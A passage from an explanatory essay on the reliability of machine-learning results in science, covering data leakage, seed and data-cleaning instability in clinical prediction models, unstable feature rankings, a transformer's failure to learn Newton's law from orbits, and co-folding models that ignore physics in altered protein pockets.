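Even with the right order, shuffling misses leakage that does not depend on the labels used in the analysis. It removes any connection between cancer type and sequencing centre, or between sepsis and blood cultures, so a model that had relied on the centre or the cultures would fail on the shuffled labels and appear sound. Researchers who suspect that a model relied on the centre can shuffle the labels only within each centre, which preserves the differences in cancer rates between centres. If the accuracy hardly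 changes, most of it probably came from the centre. This works only if some centres supplied more than one type of cancer.

### Model info sheets

Some leakage is apparent only to someone who knows where the data came from. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose that researchers fill in a 21-question form, called a model info sheet, and publish it with their paper. The researchers have to argue in it that the training and test data stayed separate at every step, that each feature is legitimate, and that the test cases represent those the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the form on the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have caught every error, which is encouraging, although they already knew what the errors were.

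The sheet can prompt a researcher to ask whether a doctor's order belongs in a sepsis model, which shuffling cannot do. But its answers can be wrong, and nobody can check them without the code and data. They are also limited by what the researchers filling it in know. The microbe researchers could truthfully have written that their normalisation did not use the cancer type, and a reviewer might have accepted that. *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024) describes a broader checklist of 32 good practices for science that uses machine learning, which Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published in 2024.

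Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious of the microbe models because the most important features included organisms that live in the sea, in plants or in extreme environments, and that nobody had ever reported in humans. Biologists can make this check quickly, but it catches only errors that look strange. *Streptococcus* is common in people, so its name would not have raised concern, even though its average count in the bladder samples was about 16,000 times too high.

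## Equally accurate models for children with head injuries

Removing leakage makes a test score more reliable, but several models may still tie for the best score while describing the same data differently, as in Breiman's Rashomon effect. The score then gives no reason to believe one of them over the others.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a model-building procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The researcher gets one of these models, and the held-out score doesn't show what the others would have done.

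### How a random seed can choose the evidence

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training cases. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and most researchers pick it arbitrarily.

Suppose a very simple model grades an eye disease from two measurements of a photograph. The first, $x_1$, is the amount of bleeding, which equals the true severity. The second, $x_2$, is a brightness reading that happens to equal $x_1$ in every photograph from the training camera. The model predicts

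$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. The two inputs are always equal, so both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its starting value, which depends on the seed. Training stops when the weights add up to 1, because every prediction is then correct. The table shows the results of two seeds for a patient with a severity of 10. The new camera always gives a brightness reading of zero.

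| Seed | Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction, training camera | Prediction, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 10 | 7 |
| B | −0.5 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 10 | 1 |

No held-out photograph from the training camera can distinguish the two models. A photograph from the new camera can.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of divergence in real networks. They trained models that scored alike on ordinary held-out data, then gave them stress tests, which use data chosen to check one requirement. Networks that graded eye disease and differed only in their random seed varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary data. The evidence from the other medical examples is weaker. A comparison of skin-disease models across skin types was exploratory, and most of the differences were no larger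 than the noise. The models for predicting kidney injury differed in the type of network unit as well as the seed, so the seed alone may not explain their disagreements.

### Nineteen versions of the same records

Researchers also make choices before training, such as how to clean the data. Rewolinski and Yu studied the effect of data cleaning using records of children who had hit their heads. A few such children have a brain injury that needs treatment such as surgery. A CT scan can find it, but the radiation slightly raises the child's risk of cancer, and only about 5% of scans find an injury. PECARN, a research network, therefore collected records from 25 emergency departments and developed a short decision rule to identify children who could safely skip the scan.

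The raw data cover more than 43,000 children and 125 variables. Staff filled in the forms during emergencies, and the data are messy as a result. A blank may mean that somebody forgot to answer, whereas the code 92 means "not applicable", such as when the form asks where a wound is and the child has none. Some children's total scores on a standard coma scale don't equal the sum of the scale's three parts.

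In spring 2025, students in Yu's graduate statistics course cleaned these data. They all had the same documentation and the same advice from a paediatric emergency doctor. Nineteen of the 57 students let the researchers use their results. Some of the 19 had kept less than a fifth of the variables, and others had dropped nearly a third of the children.

Rewolinski and Yu then applied PECARN's decision rule to all 19 datasets. The rule needs only a few variables, which every student had kept, and the researchers did not refit it. They measured its false negative rate, which usually means the share of injured children whom a rule would leave unscanned:

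$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{injured children not sent for a scan}}{\text{all injured children}}.$$

The rate ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%, a more than sevenfold difference. Rewolinski and Yu don't state the denominator. If it was the number of injured children, a rate of 0.05% would require at least 2,000 of them, which seems high for a study of mostly mild head injuries. The percentages are therefore better for comparing the datasets than for calculating how many children the rule missed.

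A fixed rule can have different error rates on the same records, depending on how blank entries are treated. Suppose 100 children in a dataset have a serious injury, and the rule recommends a scan for anyone with an altered mental state. Mental state is recorded for 95 of these children, and the rule misses two of them. It is blank for the other five, who have no other warning sign.

| Treatment of the blanks | Injured children left in the data | Missed | False negative rate |
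|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the children | 95 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Fill in "normal" | 100 | 7 | 7.0% |
| Fill in "altered" | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |

Filling in "altered" gives the lowest rate but also sends more healthy children for scans. The best choice depends on why the answers are missing. If nurses left the box blank because they were busy with a very sick child, "normal" is a bad guess. The students could not determine this from the data, so they had to use their judgement.

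To see whether a sevenfold spread is large, Rewolinski and Yu compared it with the spread from sampling. They made 100 bootstrap samples of each student's dataset. Each sample repeats some children and leaves out about 37% of them. Applying the rule to each sample shows how much its error rate depends on which children happened to come to the hospital.

The error rates varied more between the students than between bootstrap samples of any one student's data, though the two spreads were of the same order of magnitude and a few extreme datasets contributed to the difference. A confidence interval computed from one student's data would therefore have left out a source of uncertainty about as large as the one it covered.

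These were students on a course, and only a third of them shared their data, so experienced analysts might differ less. But Rewolinski and Yu cite studies from social science and ecology in which qualified teams also made reasonable but different choices and reached different conclusions.

### A threshold of 1 in 313

The first experiment could not show the effect of keeping or dropping variables outside the decision rule, because the rule uses so few. In a second experiment, Rewolinski and Yu fitted a logistic regression to each student's dataset, using 70% of the children for training and 30% for testing. They left out the treatments the children had received, since these would reveal the diagnosis. Four datasets still had missing values, which logistic regression can't handle, so the researchers had to clean these further, making some judgement calls of their own.

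The model recommends a scan if the predicted risk of a serious injury is above 1 in 313, or about 0.32%. This number comes from an estimate that one in every 313 head CT scans given to children leads to a cancer. Write $p$ for the risk of an injury, $M$ for the harm of missing it and $C$ for the harm of a cancer. If a scan always finds the injury in time, scanning does less expected harm when

$$pM > \frac{C}{313}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{313}\cdot\frac{C}{M}.$$

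Using the threshold of 1 in 313 thus means treating a missed brain injury as exactly as bad as a cancer that may appear decades later. Someone who thinks the missed injury is five times worse should scan at any risk above 1 in 1,565. How to weigh the two harms is another judgement call, and it can't be settled by measuring a model's accuracy.

The false negative rates again varied widely between students. The interquartile range of the 19 rates was wider than the corresponding range for 14 of the 19 sets of bootstrap samples. Some of this variation is ordinary sampling variation, because the students had dropped different children, so their test sets also differed.

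The study measures how much a reported error rate depends on data cleaning, which a reader needs to know before trusting a small difference between two models. Neither experiment tests whether a model reasons correctly. The first experiment used the same rule every time, so the differences in error rate are not evidence of whether the rule uses the right signs of injury.

### One patient, many risks

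A doctor deciding about one child needs to know that child's risk, and the estimate can differ a lot between models with the same overall score. Suppose two models estimate the risk of death for four patients. Ann and Ben die, and the other two survive. The first model gives Ann a risk of 90% and Ben 30%, and the second gives Ann 30% and Ben 90%. Both give the survivors less than 20%, so each model has a perfect AUROC of 1, but the second model's estimate of Ben's risk is three times the first's.

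In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) measured this instability with simulated patients whose true risks they knew. They drew 1,000 training sets of 100 people and fitted a lasso model to each. Only one of the 11 features affected the outcome. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the models' predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. The average prediction across the population was much steadier, between about 42% and 58% for 95% of the models. By the usual formula, 385 people are enough to estimate the overall risk to within five percentage points, but individual predictions still varied widely at that size. Even with 5,000 people, the prediction for someone with a true risk of 50% could be about ten points off.

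The true risk for a real patient is unknown, but researchers can refit a model on bootstrap samples and compare the predictions for each person. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, did this with records of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. A model fitted to all of them had an AUROC of 0.80. One fitted to a random 500 had an AUROC of 0.82, so a researcher with only the small dataset would have had no reason to worry. When the team refitted the small model on bootstrap samples, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of them. But for a patient whose risk of death was 20% according to the original small model, the refitted models predicted risks from about 0% to 80%. With the full dataset, the range for such a patient was 15% to 25%.

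These differences come from the choice of training patients. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) also measured the effect of the random seed alone. They trained each model 100 times and calculated the width of the range containing the middle 95% of each patient's predicted risks. The table shows these widths, in percentage points, for simulated patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

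| What changed between trainings | Training patients | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 500 | 26 | 49 |
| Training data | 5,000 | 8 | 15 |
| Seed only | 500 | 0 | 14 |
| Seed only | 5,000 | 0 | 9 |

The two models were almost equally accurate, at about 73% with 500 training patients and 74% with 5,000. The logistic regression has one best solution for a given dataset, so the seed doesn't affect it. The neural network has 33,841 adjustable numbers and many solutions that fit about equally well. Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new training data. That is reasonable for 5,000 patients, but with 500 the seed's effect was less than a third as large as that of new data.

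Their other measure is the flip rate, the chance that two of the trained models give a patient different yes-or-no decisions. If 73 of 100 models recommend treatment and 27 don't, the flip rate is $2 \times 73 \times 27 / (100 \times 99) \approx 0.40$. The neural networks trained on different sets of 500 patients had an average flip rate of about 0.40 for patients just below the decision threshold and close to zero for patients far from it. In the heart attack data, the ranges were widest for high-risk patients, but the treatment threshold was about 7%, so the doctor's decision for these patients would often have been the same whichever model was used.

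Different types of model can disagree too. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types to records of 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. All five used the same six features, and their AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.84. One patient's predicted risk ranged from 3% to 37%. Doctors investigate further at 2%, so that patient would have needed more tests whichever model was used. Another patient's predicted risk was 1.1% with a plain logistic regression and 2.8% with a version that shrinks the weights, so the choice between two very similar methods would have changed the decision.

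The researchers scored these models on the same patients they had used to build them, so the AUROCs are not held-out scores. Some of the disagreement also came from errors in the models' risk estimates. The random forest generally overestimated risk, and another model underestimated it. The neural network looked well calibrated overall, but according to the study's figures, about 5% of the patients it placed below the 2% threshold had a clot. Checking calibration among low-risk patients could have ruled out the neural network without comparing it to other models.

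### Unstable feature rankings

Researchers often rank a model's features by importance and then treat the top ones as a discovery about the disease. In the eye example, the model trained with seed A gives the most weight to bleeding and the one trained with seed B gives the most to brightness, even though both make the same predictions on every image from the training camera. Real features are rarely identical, but many are so closely related that a model can replace one with another with little loss of accuracy.

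Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested how often rankings change. They repeatedly split standard datasets at random into training and test data, 100 times each, and ranked the features with more than a dozen methods. One of their measures of agreement, average overlap, compares the top feature in two lists, then the top two, and so on:

$$\text{AO} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d},$$

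where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ features in each list. Suppose one list is age, blood pressure, smoking and the other is blood pressure, age, cholesterol. The shares in common are 0, 1 and 2/3, so the average overlap is 0.56.

The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. In one genetic dataset, a single method had an average overlap above 0.9, while all the others were below 0.3. Different methods also produced different rankings from the same data. Simple models did not reliably give more stable rankings than complicated ones.

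More accurate methods were not generally more stable. Only two datasets had a statistically significant relationship between accuracy and stability, and in one of them this was because the neural networks did very badly at both. This doesn't prove that the two are unrelated, because most methods had similar accuracy on any given dataset, which makes a moderate relationship hard to detect. But a researcher can't use a good test score as a substitute for checking the ranking.

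Gene studies have the same problem. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (Zhang, Tran and Weng, 2025) cites experiments by Łukaszuk and Krawczuk in which several types of model had similar accuracy but relied on different sets of genes. When the experimenters added noise, the set used by logistic regression changed least and the set used by random forests changed most.

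One accurate model's feature ranking is therefore weak evidence about the world. A biologist who spends a year studying its top gene may be studying one that ranked first only because of how the data were split. If the gene stays near the top across different splits and methods, that explanation becomes unlikely, but the gene could still be merely correlated with the real cause. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose five tiers of evidence for methods that interpret models. They put stability under small changes in the third tier, success on new kinds of data in the fourth, and confirmation by a new experiment in the fifth.

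### Averaging the models

Breiman's remedy of averaging many models does reduce the disagreement. If each model's prediction for a patient has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two models' predictions have correlation $\rho$, the average of $B$ models has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right).$$

With enough models, the second term nearly disappears, but the first term remains because it comes from what the models share, such as their training data.

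Miller and Blume's figures allow a rough estimate of how much averaging over seeds could help. If the effects of the seed and the data are independent, and the seed also changed whenever the data did, averaging away the seed's effect would narrow the neural network's range from 49 points to about 47 with 500 training patients, and from 15 to about 12 with 5,000. Averaging over bootstrap samples can do more because it also smooths out the effect of individual patients, but it can't add patients who were never in the data. Riley and colleagues point out that random forests' predictions can be unstable even though they already average many trees.

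Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, compared an ordinary neural network with an average of 200 networks trained on bootstrap samples. The average had about the same AUROC and much steadier predictions. But its member networks used the features differently from one another, so there was no single explanation of how it reached a prediction. Matijevic and Yau propose training one network with a penalty for differing from the bootstrapped networks' predictions. With the penalty, the network's predictions on heart attack data were typically 1.9 percentage points from the bootstrapped networks' median, down from 5.9.

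That improvement partly follows from the design, because the penalty encourages nearly the same property that the measure scores. The same is true of the average of 200 networks. A harder test would be to repeat the whole procedure on new patients from the same population and see how much each person's prediction changes.

Averaging can also produce agreement on a wrong answer. In the eye example, different seeds are equally likely to favour either measurement, so the average of many models gives each a weight of about 0.5. On the new camera, the average then predicts about 5 for the patient with a severity of 10, whichever seeds are used. This is less accurate than seed A's prediction of 7.

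### Disagreement and truth

D'Amour and colleagues accept that even when equally accurate models disagree, some of them may have learned the right structure. In the eye example, if the seed set a starting difference of 1 between the weights, training would end with a weight of 1 on bleeding and 0 on brightness, and the model would be right on any camera. Identifying that model requires a stress test, or knowledge from outside the data about which measurement to trust.

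An unstable model can also be useful. Riley and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. If doctors treat everyone above 10%, they would treat this patient wherever the true risk falls in that range. Giving statins to people with a high predicted risk may also reduce heart disease in a country even if some individual predictions are unreliable. This defence works for a health ministry, but less well for a patient near the threshold deciding whether to take the drug.

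Two models can give the same person different risks and both be right if they use different information. If 1% of all two-year-olds with a head injury need treatment, but 3% of those who are also vomiting do, then for a vomiting two-year-old, a model that uses only age should predict 1% and one that also uses vomiting should predict 3%. This can't explain the disagreement over blood clots, because all five models used the same six features. Among patients with the same values for those features, there is only one true proportion with a clot, so predictions of 3% and 37% can't both be close to it. The researchers had records of 6,087 patients, so they could estimate that proportion by counting the clots among patients with similar values.

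## Planetary orbits and protein binding

Researchers can check a model's reasoning about planetary orbits against Newton's law of gravity. They can't do this for a model that predicts hidden brain injuries from a child's symptoms, because nobody can write down the process that links the two. Drug binding is an intermediate case, since it is hard to calculate how a small molecule will sit in a protein, but chemists know which forces hold it there. For both orbits and drug binding, researchers have found very accurate models whose answers break the known rules when the task or the input changes.

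### Kepler's rules and Newton's law

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits with three rules, which *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) summarises. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, they sweep out equal areas in equal times, and those farther from the Sun take longer to complete an orbit. Kepler could predict a planet's position to within a small fraction of a degree, but his rules do not mention a force. He treated the ellipse as a basic fact, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, while Newton derived it from a force that weakens with the square of the distance:

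$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law explains the motion of moons and comets.

Kepler's rules can be used to derive how the Sun's force on a planet depends on distance. A planet on a circular orbit of radius $r$ and period $T$ accelerates towards the Sun at $4\pi^2r/T^2$. By Kepler's third rule, $T^2$ is proportional to $r^3$, so the acceleration is proportional to $1/r^2$. Kepler never derived this, and a model can predict orbits accurately without deriving it either.

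### A model that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, would learn Newton's law of gravitation from planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol. The transformer, which has 109 million adjustable numbers, learned to predict the next symbol, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

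On held-out solar systems, the model's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet hasn't moved when predicting one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

A few examples of a new task usually fit many patterns. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these patterns rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should generalise according to a planet's state, meaning its relative position and velocity and the masses involved.

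They also tried the idea on a much simpler problem, in which a counter moves along a line of five squares. "Right" and "right, right, left" both move it from the first square to the second. Suppose a researcher labels each square 0 or 1 at random, then shows the model a few sequences of moves, each with the label of the square where the counter ends up. A model that tracks the counter's position should give the two sequences above the same label.

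For the orbits, the probe works as follows:

1. Choose a simple function of the state, such as a weighted sum of its parts.
2. Calculate its value at one point in each of 100 orbits.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these 100 examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Record the copy's predictions for orbits that were not among the examples.
5. Repeat with other functions until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
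6. For each pair of orbits, measure how similar the copies' predictions are.

If $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the prediction for orbit $x$ by the copy trained on dataset $D$, the similarity of two orbits is

$$\hat{I}(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i)-\hat{m}_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big].$$

A value near zero means the copies treat the two orbits alike. Vafa and colleagues calculated the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the transformer generalised by state, its similarities would match the oracle's.

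The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. On the line of five squares, another transformer always predicted a legal next move. But on scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. It was more likely to confuse two positions if they allowed the same next moves, which suggests that it had learned mainly what it needed to predict the next move.

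### Asking for the force

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit model to predict force directly. They gave it the true force at 1% of the recorded points for the eight planets of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. An oracle predicted each of those forces well by averaging the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states.

They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in thousands of other solar systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. Two of them were

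$$F \propto \cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Three of the five did not include the distance at all. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model and the same set of test cases, so the five formulas can't all describe the model. Its predictions may have been too erratic for any short formula to fit, in which case the search fitted the noise in each sample. But the predictions did not follow Newton's law, because the search would probably have found it if they had, as it did for the oracle.

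Another problem is that the simulated planets were too light for their masses to affect their orbits. A heavy planet and a light one that start with the same position and velocity follow the same path, but the force on the heavy one is greater, so the path alone does not determine the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the model two true forces from every test system. In the experiment on our solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces to remove the effect of its mass. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The search then returned $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong.

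### What fine-tuning can reveal

Fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to test. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes between bringing out an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. If the orbit model had predicted the forces well after fine-tuning on thousands of examples, it might have learned the law from them. Vafa and colleagues reduced this risk in the probe by using only 100 examples at a time. However, a failure after so few examples might mean only that fine-tuning did not bring out something the model had learned.

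Their own results for the board game Othello suggest that the probe can miss useful knowledge. A transformer trained to predict legal moves scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But when both learned to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, so training on legal moves had taught it something about the board. However, models with better probe scores generally did better on such tasks.

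The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that the largest language models, which are about 10,000 times the size of the orbit model, might succeed where it failed. Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, then asked for the values at the other positions without saying that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. This is weak evidence about current models, since the test covered only five solar systems and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

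Other tests do not require fine-tuning the model on a new task. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) studies models that compress what they observe into an internal state and predict how that state will change after an action. If a model is faithful, its predicted state should match the state it produces by compressing what it observes after the action is taken in the real environment. None of the leading models studied solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully, which supports Vafa and colleagues' general point.

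### Training choices that lead to the force

A model can also fail because it represents the situation inaccurately, even if it has learned the law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) makes this point about models that generate video. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in the orbit model. The model's 7,000 symbols start with random internal codes, so the codes for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones until training changes them. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these codes had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. With positions this imprecise, the model can't accurately calculate distance, which the force depends on.

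The bins also hide the force in a more direct way. Over three consecutive positions, the acceleration is approximately

$$\vec{a} \approx \frac{\vec{r}_{t+1} - 2\vec{r}_t + \vec{r}_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

For the Earth at weekly intervals, the numerator of this fraction is about 0.0145 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and each bin is 0.0143 times that distance wide. For Jupiter, the numerator is less than a twentieth of a bin. Three weekly positions are therefore rounded too coarsely to recover the force, and a model has to use a longer stretch of the orbit.

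Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, which Vafa and colleagues had found worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the models robust to such errors, and exact coordinates then worked better than bins.

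They also varied how many past positions the model could see. The formula above gives the next position from just the acceleration and the last two positions. The researchers then used linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The table shows how well the probes worked.

| Past positions visible | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
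|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model represented Newton's force almost perfectly when given two positions, but represented Kepler's ellipse when given 100. The models given more positions also predicted more accurately, so choosing the one with the lowest error would have favored Kepler's description over Newton's.

In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu replies to Vafa and colleagues that the transformer had learned Kepler's laws. But the evidence comes from new models that used exact coordinates, and it may not apply to the original model with its blurred map. Liu's broader and stronger point is that several descriptions can predict the same orbits equally well, and training only on orbits does little to favor Newton's. He suggests training on more varied problems, including chaotic motion, where continuing an ellipse would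 fail.

The model that succeeded with two positions had some help from the researchers. They chose that number because they knew the form of Newton's law. Every sun in their data also had the same pull, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the suns' masses tenfold. When the sun's mass is unknown, two positions are not enough to predict the third. In earlier work that Vafa and colleagues cite, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from another kind of neural network after building Newton's laws of motion into it.

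The probes also show only that the force can be read from the network, not that the network uses it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from it with an $R^2$ of 1.00. When they replaced the energy signal with one from another state, the prediction hardly changed. Force is more likely than energy to be used, because a model that sees only two positions needs something equivalent to the acceleration to predict the third. Overwriting the force signal in Liu and colleagues' models would test whether the models use it.

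### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Proteins are chains of amino acids folded into complicated shapes, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the ligand's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and atoms are one to a few ångströms across.

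*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 correctly placed about 81% of the ligands in a standard test, and over 93% when given the location of the binding pocket. AutoDock Vina, a program that scores ligand positions using simplified physics, correctly placed about 60% when given the same information.

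To test whether this accuracy came from knowledge of the forces, Masters and colleagues altered the binding pocket. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place. In three separate versions, they replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, and the second used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

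They gave the altered proteins to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also simulated the forces between the atoms to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay in the pocket.

| Pocket | Chance of binding in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | All put ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine | 42% | All put ATP in the pocket |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two keep ATP entirely in the pocket, and two move it but keep it near |
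| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All put ATP in the pocket |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it first appears. Glycine removes the side chains but leaves the protein's backbone, which also holds the ATP, so the simulation still predicts some binding. The other two changes are much stronger evidence because they leave no room for the ATP. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

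The models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorised it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a structure that none of the models had trained on, the protein MEK1 bound to an inhibitor. Three of the four models correctly predicted the inhibitor's position in the unaltered protein and barely changed their prediction after any of the alterations. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, was wrong even for the unaltered protein.

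According to a reviewer's report published by Nature Communications, an earlier draft tested only two proteins. The final paper adds a test of AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein-ligand pairs. More than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly stayed within 2 ångströms of their original positions after each kind of alteration to the protein. The model's confidence score was little help in detecting this. Among predictions with a score above 80, 78% were within 2 ångströms for the unaltered proteins, compared with 42% to 52% after the alterations.

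The researchers also altered the ligands, first replacing ATP's negatively charged end with groups carrying one to three positive charges, which the positively charged pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the ligand out when it had three charges, while the other two models hardly moved it. In another test, the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one by one, which blocks the bonds that hold it in its protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But their simulation gave glucose an 81% chance of staying bound with one methyl group and a 6% chance with two, so Chai-1 moved it out too early.

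### Are the altered proteins a fair test?

One might object that no model should have to handle the altered pockets, because they are unlike anything in nature. The models are also trained on structures in which a ligand is bound. They have no output for "does not bind", so they must place the ligand somewhere, and its usual pocket is a reasonable guess. They can place it elsewhere on the protein's surface, but their training has rarely required that.

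This is a good objection to using the results to estimate how often the models fail in ordinary drug research. It is weaker as a defence of the claim that they have learned physics. Atoms repel each other at close range in any protein, so a model that had learned this should not predict overlapping atoms with high confidence. The models may still have learned some physics, since some of them did move the charged ligands and the methylated glucose.

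Masters and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the results. Most co-folding models look up related proteins and use their sequences and structures as a guide. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, so changing 11 of them leaves over 96% of the chain unchanged, and the search probably returns the same related proteins as before. This can't explain every such failure, because ESMFold does not look up related proteins, and *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that the protein shapes both models predict also stay the same when they shouldn't.

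### Newer binding models

More recent tests use real ligands to check whether the models work on structures that were not in their training data, with mixed results. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a case is to the training data. The models sometimes fail to generate the correct position, and sometimes generate it but rank another one higher.

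*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* is more encouraging. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, each placed more than half of the 557 ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions on a protein from the COVID-19 virus. Researchers determined these structures after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised them. However, the models missed common changes in the protein's shape, such as the opening of a large loop.

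Genesis (2026), which develops a newer model called Pearl, says Pearl's results reflect "genuine generalization rather than memorization" because the protein structure it supplied to the model was newer than the training data. The model cannot have memorised that exact structure, but the training data could still contain very similar ones. To find out whether a new mutation will stop a drug from binding, a chemist needs a test with altered proteins as well as one with new ligands. Lill, one of the researchers who altered the binding pockets, would prefer to build physical and chemical laws into future models, according to the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics*.

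### When nobody knows the mechanism

Like the reality check in PCS, a test against known physics can refute the claim that a model applies a particular law but can't prove it. One confident prediction of overlapping atoms shows that a model doesn't always account for the space atoms take up. Known laws can also help compare ways of training, and in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says he hopes the probe will provide a test bed for this. But a training choice that suits gravity may not suit another problem. A planet's last two positions can be enough to predict its next one, but a patient's last two blood tests may not reveal an illness from ten years ago.

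Researchers can't run the full tests when the mechanism is what they want to discover. The inductive bias probe requires them to specify the true state, and a linear probe requires them to know which quantity to look for. Nobody could have tested the orbit model's force predictions before Newton. Testing a model by altering its input requires less knowledge. A chemist doesn't need a complete theory of binding to know that a pocket full of bulky rings has no room for ATP, just as doctors didn't need a complete theory of pneumonia to see that asthma doesn't protect people from it.

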